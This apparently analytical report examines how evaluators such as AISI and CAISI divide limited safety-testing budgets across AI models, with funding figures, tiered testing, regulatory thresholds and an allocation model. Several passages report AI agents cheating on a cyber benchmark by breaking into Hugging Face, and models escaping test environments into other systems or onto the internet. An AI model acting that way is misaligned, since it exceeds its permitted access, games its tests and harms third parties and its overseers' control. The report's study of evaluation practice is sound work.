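# Allocating limited safety-evaluation budgets across AI models and developers

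## What is being allocated, and why is it scarce?

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into a computer network or by evading the control of the people who run it. These evaluations are run by developers, the organisations that train models, and by outside evaluators, including government institutes, non-profits and paid auditors. An outside evaluator has far less staff, money and time than it would need to examine every consequential model in depth, so it has to decide which models and developers to test, how thoroughly, and when to test them again. The decision is partly statistical, since some models are more likely than others to contain a dangerous flaw and some flaws would do more damage. It is also strategic, because developers and attackers may learn what the evaluator tests and act on it.

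Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also began as an AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, PBS News used a newer name for it, CAISSI, and said its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026).

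### What an evaluation consumes

AISI tests how far a model can assist a cyber attack and whether it can carry out AI research and copy itself without help. It also tests the safeguards meant to stop misuse, whether the model behaves as its developers intended, and whether they could still control it if it did not.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how a single run works. The evaluator takes a benchmark, which is a structured set of tasks, and has the model attempt each task several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try. Each attempt is a trial. In a typical cyber benchmark, each task is a "capture the flag" exercise: the model must find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The version of AISI's suite used in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has 71 such tasks with five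 attempts at each, or 355 trials per model. Every trial uses computing power, which evaluators measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Compute is the easiest constraint to measure, but the shortage of specialists is probably worse. Specialists write the tasks, build the sealed environments the model works in, and check the results for signs that a failure came from the test rather than the model. They are hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private firms, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI also pays less than the private sector, though *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing strong technical staff into government anyway.

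Days of access are also scarce, because an evaluator that wants to influence a release has to finish before it, and the developer sets the release date. The evaluator needs more than ordinary access. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it may measure those refusals instead of the model's underlying capability. For this reason, developers give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes. CAISI has earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

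A bigger budget does not secure that cooperation. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and the effects became clear in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote in September that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he named no other model. An evaluator in this position can have staff and money available and still be unable to test the model that worries it most.

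### Breadth, depth and frequency

An evaluator can spend its resources on breadth, depth or frequency. Breadth is the number of different models it tests. Depth is the effort it puts into each model, which it can increase with more tasks, more repetitions, longer attempts, or more expert hours spent trying to get the best out of the model. Frequency is how often it retests models that their developers have changed. All three draw on the same staff and time.

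The frequency of testing is easy to neglect because a model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of a model it called Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If AISI had stopped after the first checkpoint, its verdict on "Mythos Preview" would soon have been out of date and too reassuring.

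### The supply, and the rate of releases

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period this sum covers, so £66 million remains the latest firm annual figure.

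CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, FedScoop reports. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the British budget of £66 million is about $89 million, against $10 million for the American one, so the ratio is nearer nine to one. Neither budget is solely for evaluation, because AISI also researches remedies and funds outside scientists, and CAISI also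 sets standards.

It is unclear how many models these budgets cover. According to The Decoder, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time it signed its three new agreements, but several of those evaluations may concern the same model. AISI's description of its own work gives no total, though its published studies suggest the scale. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from an eighteen-month period, and the study by McFadyen and colleagues covers twelve.

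Those twelve also give a floor for the rate of release. All come from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were released between April 2025 and April 2026, which is close to one a month. Eight came out in the last six months of that span, but the bunching may mean nothing, because McFadyen and colleagues picked the models to study test methods, not to take a census. The list also leaves out Google, Microsoft, xAI and every other developer. Even if CAISI had spent its entire $10 million on only these twelve models, it would have had about $830,000 for each, and that would have had to cover salaries, buildings and standards work too.

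### Why an informative test keeps getting dearer

While the number of models grows, a useful test of each model also takes more effort. AISI made this case in *More compute, more capability*, a briefing that MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to 3 July 2026. The paper by McFadyen and colleagues gives the technical detail.

An evaluator normally caps the number of tokens a model may use on a task, to keep the test affordable. AISI studied how raising the cap affects scores. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five public benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with ten attempts per task. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, and models could answer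 repeatedly and summarise their earlier work to continue past their memory limits. They also included cyber results that AISI had collected earlier under a similar procedure: ten models on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and five models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a cap of 100 million.

On the cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate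 from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger cap also made the trend in apparent progress about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

The effect varies by task and depends heavily on the starting cap. AISI reports gains of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the cap rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. But evaluators often run those benchmarks with generous caps already, and McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual range added only 1.3 percentage points on one software benchmark, 0.3 on the other, and 0.3 on a medical benchmark. It added nearly 12 points on a mathematics benchmark, though the gain varied widely between models. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. That is plausible, and unwelcome, because cyber attack is one of the domains that safety evaluators care about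 most. However, the evidence is limited because the models come from two developers and, in the cyber runs, the model always learned whether it had succeeded.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier work by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the budget again. Newer models also make better use of large budgets than older ones did, so a cap that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what this year's can do. A low score under a low cap is ambiguous, since the model may be incapable or may have run out of tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a difference large enough to move it across a danger threshold.

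Individual runs still cost little money. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never as much as $60, though some of Irregular's hardest challenges came close to $100. At the average price, the 355 trials of the cyber suite cost roughly $3,600 for one model on one benchmark, which even CAISI could afford many times over. Agent benchmarks elsewhere have costs of the same order. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and about $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 for each model on each benchmark. Both figures cover a single pass, and reliable estimates need several.

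So time explains more of the scarcity than tokens do, at least at these sizes. An evaluator with enough money can run a hundred short attempts in parallel, but the steps of one long attempt have to run in order. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, AISI notes, while faster release cycles leave fewer days to run them.

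Better methods recover some of the loss. AISI's free tool optstop stops sampling a task once the estimate is precise enough, and in trials on public benchmarks it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. An evaluator that had planned few runs would save less. Stopping early is riskiest in the case that matters for safety, when a model succeeds very rarely and even one success would be an important finding. The tool requires extra data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%.

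### The allocation problem

A small model makes the choice precise. Suppose that an evaluator faces several AI models, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$. Model $i$ contains a dangerous flaw with probability $q_i$. If the developer ships the model with the flaw still in it, the flaw causes harm $L_i$. The evaluator spends $x_i$ weeks on model $i$, and if there is a flaw, the testing misses it with probability

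$$e^{-x_i/k}.$$

The constant $k$ measures how hard flaws are to find. The exponential form follows from assuming that testing is equally likely to turn up the flaw in any week, given that it has not done so already, and $k$ is then the average number of weeks the search would take. The probability of finding a flaw that is there, $1 - e^{-x_i/k}$, is the coverage of model $i$. With a total of $T$ weeks to spend, the evaluator's problem is to choose the $x_i$ so as to

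$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i L_i \, e^{-x_i/k} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = T, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The sum is the expected harm that remains after testing. Breadth is the number of models with $x_i$ above zero, and depth is the size of each $x_i$. A retest counts as another item on the list, with its own probability of a flaw.

The formula leaves out a lot. It measures staff, compute and access all in weeks, although a developer can withhold access however many weeks the evaluator has. It treats a flaw as harmless once the evaluator has found it, which assumes that the developer repairs it or holds the model back. It also assumes that the evaluator knows $q_i$ and $L_i$, which in practice it can only guess. Finally, it holds $q_i$ fixed whatever the evaluator does. This is reasonable for a chance failure, meaning a flaw whose location does not depend on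 where anyone looks, but doubtful once developers or attackers respond to the testing.

AISI's findings on compute correspond to a larger $k$. Four weeks of testing give 63% coverage when $k$ is 4 weeks, but only 39% when it is 8. The exponential curve may even overstate coverage, because it levels off quickly, whereas AISI's cyber scores were still rising at the largest budgets it tried.

We can compare allocation rules using one example with invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm. An evaluator has 12 weeks and three models to consider, and $k$ is 4 weeks for each model.

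| Model | Harm if a flaw ships ($L$) | Probability of a flaw ($q$) | Expected harm with no testing ($qL$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 0.20 | 4 |

Model A might be the flagship of a careful developer. It is unlikely to have a flaw, but if it does, very many people would be exposed to it. Model C is a smaller system from a developer with weaker safety work, and Model B lies between them. With no testing, the expected harm is 11. If the evaluator spends all 12 weeks on one model, it reaches 95% coverage of that model and learns nothing about the other two. Raising all three to 90% coverage would take a little over 9 weeks each, or nearly 28 weeks in total.

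## How are models and developers chosen for evaluation today?

AISI does not try to test every model. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It said it chose among them by estimating how likely a system was to have harmful capabilities, based partly on the amount of compute used to train it, and by considering how accessible the system would be. Both openly released models and those that customers could reach only through a company's own service were eligible.

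In the allocation problem above, accessibility affects the harm $L$, since a flaw in a widely available model can reach more people. Training compute affects both $L$ and $q$, because a more capable model has more ways to be dangerous. But neither input measures how carefully the developer worked, which can differ a great deal between two models of the same size.

### Frontier-first selection at AISI

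The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave a fuller account later in 2024. In its first year, AISI had taken a frontier-first approach, concentrating on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capability. An evaluator cannot know how capable a model is before testing it, so AISI used training compute as a proxy, based on scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. AISI acknowledged that the proxy was imperfect and could miss other risky systems.

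AISI was piloting a three-tier system for deciding how deeply to test each model it had chosen. Surprising or worrying results at one tier led to more intensive work at the next.

| Tier | Work | Duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report | The starting point |
| 2, standard | Manual efforts to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the previous state of the art in a domain of concern |
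| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human users | Several weeks | A significant jump in capability, or worrying findings in tier 2 |

In red-teaming, specialists probe the model the way a hostile or determined user would. This takes them many hours, so AISI usually tried each scenario only once. The tiers save specialists' time as long as the quicker, lower-tier tests identify the models that warrant higher-tier testing. AISI called it an open scientific question how far one tier's results could substitute for a higher tier's, and described the scheme as an ideal it was still working towards.

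The scheme has two weaknesses even if the automated tests are accurate. The first is that a model needs about a month to go through all three tiers, and developers have often allowed much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run tier 1, but barely enough to check and report the results, and too little for tier 3.

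The other weakness is that the trigger for tier 2 compares a model with the previous state of the art. A model that only equals the best existing system would not trigger tier 2, even if its safeguards were far weaker. The rule works well for detecting new capabilities but poorly for detecting when a less careful developer makes an existing capability available.

AISI also considered when to retest a model. It would prefer to retest when a model passes the previous state of the art, during training or after release. It would also retest after a significant change to the system, such as a new tool, a longer memory or a service that lets customers train the model further. Finally, it would retest when someone other than the developer publishes a better method for running the model as an agent, or a new way around its safeguards. AISI described this approach as more sophisticated than the one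 it was then using.

That account is about two years old, but the priority remains. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the 2025 name change, describes exercises on the most advanced models, both before and after deployment. The order of work also looks similar. In cyber security, AISI runs rapid automated tests for a basic picture, then has teams of cyber and AI specialists look for the upper limit of what the model can do, because the automated tests often miss it. Its testing of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 also fits a rule of testing frontier models first. However, AISI has since tested at least one model well behind the frontier, in a joint project with its American counterpart.

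### CAISI's agreements and its tests of Chinese models

Which American models CAISI evaluates depends on its agreements with their developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements allow tests before release, assessments after release and other research. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five developers as every major American frontier laboratory, although the list leaves out Meta. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law when it signed them.

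This gives CAISI some access to five developers and lets it decide how to divide its effort among their models. Outsiders can't easily tell how it does so. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety documents for recent models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI may have tested those models' safeguards in more depth. Or CAISI may have concentrated on capabilities or reported its findings through classified channels, since its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

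Chinese developers have no such agreements, but CAISI can test many of their models without one because they are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. CAISI appears to choose the strongest Chinese model of the moment. In late 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

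Safety is only part of the reason CAISI evaluates the models it does. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the AI Action Plan's instruction to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The government also learns from CAISI's comparisons how far ahead American companies are. A budget that serves these purposes may not go to the models with the greatest expected harm. For example, an open-weight model from a European developer would fall outside both the five agreements and the instruction on China.

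The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows what such an evaluation can offer when time and access are limited. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so this estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

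The benchmark requires a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

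These results would have been a weak reason to escalate under AISI's tiers, since Kimi K3 was clearly below the state of the art. But the American models were tested with their safeguards off and are offered to the public with them on, while Kimi K3 was released without such safeguards. According to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. Scores for attacking skill do little to predict that kind of behaviour.

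CAISI's choices have since become harder to follow. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies and that officials had blocked it from publishing assessments. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

### A secret threshold in the United States

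A second American rule, set out in an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, selects models by measured capability. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, will use a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the order asks developers of those models to give government agencies and selected private partners access for 30 days before release. Developers may decline to join the scheme, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

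Thirty days would give evaluators roughly enough time for AISI's three tiers, and measuring capability directly avoids the errors of using compute as a proxy. But a cyber threshold could miss a model whose main danger is in biology. It also shifts some of the work to an earlier stage, since the NSA has to test a model to decide whether to test it further.

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. According to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House completed the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not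 released the framework by 10 September.

### Thresholds in European and Illinois law

The European Union's AI Act uses a public threshold for training compute. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

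Like AISI's early rule, the Act's threshold is based on training compute. AISI looked for models near the current best, and there are only ever a few of those, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models each year as large training runs become common, unless the Commission raises it. The extra testing is easier to fund under the Act than it would be for a public institute, because the developer pays for most of it, but the demand for qualified outside evaluators still grows.

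That demand comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. To use it, the developer must foresee no materially different route to harm, find that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would raise the risk. The second is for a developer that searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none.

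The first exception is a sensible way to save effort on minor updates, although the developer makes the comparison itself. Its weakness is the light benchmark. If a small token budget keeps the new model from showing what it can do, as happened in AISI's experiments, the model may look no more capable than its predecessor and miss the external test that would have revealed the difference. Under the second exception, the duty to use external evaluators lapses when there are too few of them. Which models go without an external test then depends on whether their developers could find an available evaluator, which has little to do with the models' risk.

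For models that get an external evaluation, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model queries and read its answers, which they consider suitable for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. The middle level adds limited information from inside the model and substantial documentation, and is meant for releases with a significant jump in capability. The highest gives full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to train it further, and is meant for a step change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. The proposal resembles AISI's tiers, but it rations access as well as labour. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

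Illinois's SB 315 selects companies rather than models, requiring large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. Under a fixed schedule, no developer can avoid an audit by arguing that its latest model is only a minor update. But annual audits are slow for an industry in which two companies released twelve models in a year. A model could be released just after one audit and replaced before the next.

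### Developers' own triggers

Developers run most evaluations themselves, and their published frameworks set out when a model needs a new one. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. The second condition covered models that improved a lot without another large training run. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the old thresholds are now mainly useful as an example of a trigger that outsiders could understand and partly check.

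OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework relies more on judgement. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reassesses a released model if a change in its conditions of use, such as publishing its weights, means the earlier findings no longer apply. An incremental update needs a new assessment only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

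That last condition is circular, because OpenAI has to do some testing to discover that an update is unexpectedly capable, and the depth of that first test determines what it will notice. Anthropic's older rule avoided this problem by counting inputs, but it treated all fourfold increases alike. Both rules leave the measurement to the developer, which has the best information about its models but also the strongest interest in releasing them quickly.

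### Non-profits and embedded evaluators

A non-profit evaluator has neither the legal powers of a regulator nor the standing of a government institute, so its choice of models depends heavily on which developers give it access. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley. Some of its recent work followed incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. METR documented the episode with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and then began to investigate Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An incident is strong evidence that something is wrong with a model or its controls, so investigating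 it is a good use of limited time. But choosing models this way cannot prevent the first incident, and it misses failures that nobody notices.

Other work came by invitation. In November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems. Anthropic had let METR interview researchers and see sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence in its conclusions, but acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the report harder for others to check.

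Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to make inside access more regular. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An ordinary outside evaluator gets a finished model for a few days.

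Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead it. Accenture was already a commercial partner, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that such a relationship should rule a firm out. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and it acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding remained unsettled. By mid-October it had given METR employee-level access. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* put the METR team at six people and argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. McCandlish described METR's study of development speed as separate from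 the embedding pledge.

OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The dispute matters for coverage because embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from staff who feel free to talk.

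Embedding evaluators with a developer is the most concentrated allocation in use. One developer gets months of attention and the others get none, and the developer makes the choice. AP points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

### What falls between the rules

The same rule can cover one kind of model well and ignore another.

| Rule | Small developers | Open-weight models | Models used only inside a company | Updates after release |
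|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's frontier-first selection | Only near the frontier | Eligible | Only if the developer gives access | Major changes are a reason to retest |
| CAISI's agreements | Not covered | Separate tests of leading Chinese models | Some unreleased models | Agreements allow them |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Above the compute threshold, or by designation | Covered above the threshold | Mostly outside until the model reaches the market | No external test if "similarly safe or safer" |
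| Embedded evaluators | Not covered | Only the host's own | Covered, within the agreed access | Covered while the evaluator stays |

Small developers fare worst, and the three-model example shows when this matters. Suppose the evaluator follows a strict frontier-first rule and spends all 12 weeks on Model A, the flagship. Expected harm falls only from 11 to about 9.1, because A contributed just 2 units to begin with. Spending the same 12 weeks on Model C would cut the total to about 7.2, and spending them on Model B would cut it to about 6.3.

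The numbers are invented, and a defender of the rule can reasonably dispute them. If the probabilities stayed the same but a flaw in A caused more than 250 units of harm instead of 100, A would become the best single choice. Someone who thinks the most capable models could cause harm on a different scale from the rest should therefore favour frontier-first selection, even if the developers of those models are careful. The case for frontier-first selection weakens as less capable models become able to cause serious harm. Kimi K3's one complete run through "The Last Ones" suggests that this is starting to happen in cyber security.

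Testing the frontier first also gives governments some warning of what anyone will be able to run next year, if open-weight models trail the best closed models by about eight months. The warning covers only capabilities, because testing a closed model's safeguards reveals nothing about the safeguards of the open models that later match it. CAISI also noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before its weights are public, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 came only four days before the planned release of its weights.

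Models that a company uses only internally pose the opposite problem, because no public release sets a date for evaluating them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so a rule tied to release dates would have applied too late. Including internal models can also change estimates of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress becomes clear only when the unreleased models in METR's study are included. Embedded evaluators are best placed to examine these systems, followed by institutes with access to unreleased models, but both depend on the developer's consent.

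After release, the difficulty is mostly the number of updates. A developer can change a model many times in the months that a thorough evaluation and its follow-up would take, and most of the changes will be harmless. Exempting minor updates is therefore reasonable, provided that someone checks a few of them without relying on the developer's description. AISI's third reason for a retest is harder to schedule for, because a new agent framework or a new way around safeguards can make several released models more dangerous on the same day. The evaluator then has a queue of models to retest, although no developer has changed anything.

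## How should a budget be divided when failures arise by chance?

If every flaw is a chance failure, the evaluator should spend each week of a fixed budget on the model where it reduces expected harm the most. It should continue until another week would reduce expected harm equally on every model it is testing, which economists call equalising marginal returns. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) similarly describes audit targets that differ in how much expected harm a given effort removes.

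### Equal marginal returns

After $x_i$ weeks of testing, model $i$ still carries an expected harm of $q_i L_i e^{-x_i/k}$. Further testing reduces that harm at a rate of

$$\frac{q_i L_i}{k}\, e^{-x_i/k}$$

per week. The rate falls as testing goes on, because the evaluator is more and more likely to have found the flaw already. If the rate is higher for Model B than for Model C, moving an hour from C to B lowers the total. Such improvements run out only when the rates are equal. A model gets no time at all if its rate is below the common level even before testing starts.

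In the running example $k$ is 4 weeks for all three models, so equal rates mean equal expected harm remaining. B starts with an expected harm of 5, C with 4 and A with 2. The evaluator therefore begins with B, and after 0.9 weeks has brought B's expected harm down to 4, level with C's. It then divides its time between B and C until both are down to 2, which takes 2.8 weeks on each. By this point it has used 6.4 of its 12 weeks and spent none on A. All three models are now level, so it divides the remaining 5.6 weeks equally among them, at 1.9 weeks each.

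The algebra gives the same answer. If $r$ is the expected harm remaining on each model, then $x_i = k \ln (q_i L_i / r)$, and the three terms must add up to 12 weeks:

$$4 \ln \frac{2 \times 5 \times 4}{r^3} = 12, \qquad r^3 = 40\,e^{-3} \approx 1.99, \qquad r \approx 1.26.$$

| Model | Expected harm with no testing | Weeks | Coverage | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.9 | 37% | 1.26 |
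| B | 5 | 5.5 | 75% | 1.26 |
| C | 4 | 4.6 | 69% | 1.26 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | | 3.77 |

An equal split of 4 weeks each would leave 4.05 units of expected harm, and the optimal rule leaves only 7% less. The gain is small because the three models have fairly similar initial expected harms. When $k$ is the same for all models and every model gets some time, the ratio of the harm left by the optimal rule to the harm left by an equal split equals the geometric mean of the initial expected harms divided by their arithmetic mean. Here that is 3.42 divided by 3.67. If the initial expected harms were instead 1, 1 and 9, which also total 11, the optimal rule would leave 2.30 units, or 43% less than an equal split.

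Model A gets the least time even though a flaw in it would do the most harm. That flaw would be twice as harmful as one in B but only one-fifth as likely, so a week spent on A prevents less harm on average. An adversary who knew the allocation could exploit A's shorter evaluation, but when flaws arise by chance, their likelihood doesn't depend on the allocation.

The result also assumes that harm counts in proportion to its size, so that one disaster of 100 units is as bad as five of 20. Many people would reject this assumption for catastrophes. An evaluator who does could instead square each $L$ before applying the rule, which gives A 4.9 weeks, B 5.8 and C 1.3.

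In real evaluations, staff also have to arrange access and prepare a test environment before they can start testing. Suppose this setup takes one week per model. Testing all three models leaves 9 weeks for the tests themselves, and the expected remaining harm is 4.85. Skipping A leaves 10 weeks for testing B and C and lowers the expected remaining harm to 4.56, even though A ships untested. Setup time is therefore a reason to test fewer models in more depth.

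Whether a model that is harder to test should get more or less time depends on the size of the budget. If flaws in A took twice as long to find ($k$ = 8 weeks), A would get almost no time, because each week spent on it would achieve less. With a much larger budget, A would get the largest share. AISI found that the strongest models need the largest token budgets to show what they can do, so flagship models may well have a high $k$. If so, a badly underfunded evaluator could reasonably spend a smaller share of its budget on them than a well-funded one would.

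### Two-stage screening

The rule needs an estimate of $q$ for each model, which a cheap test can improve. In two-stage screening, the evaluator gives every model a cheap test, then gives a deep test to the models that the first one flags. AISI's tiers are a version of this.

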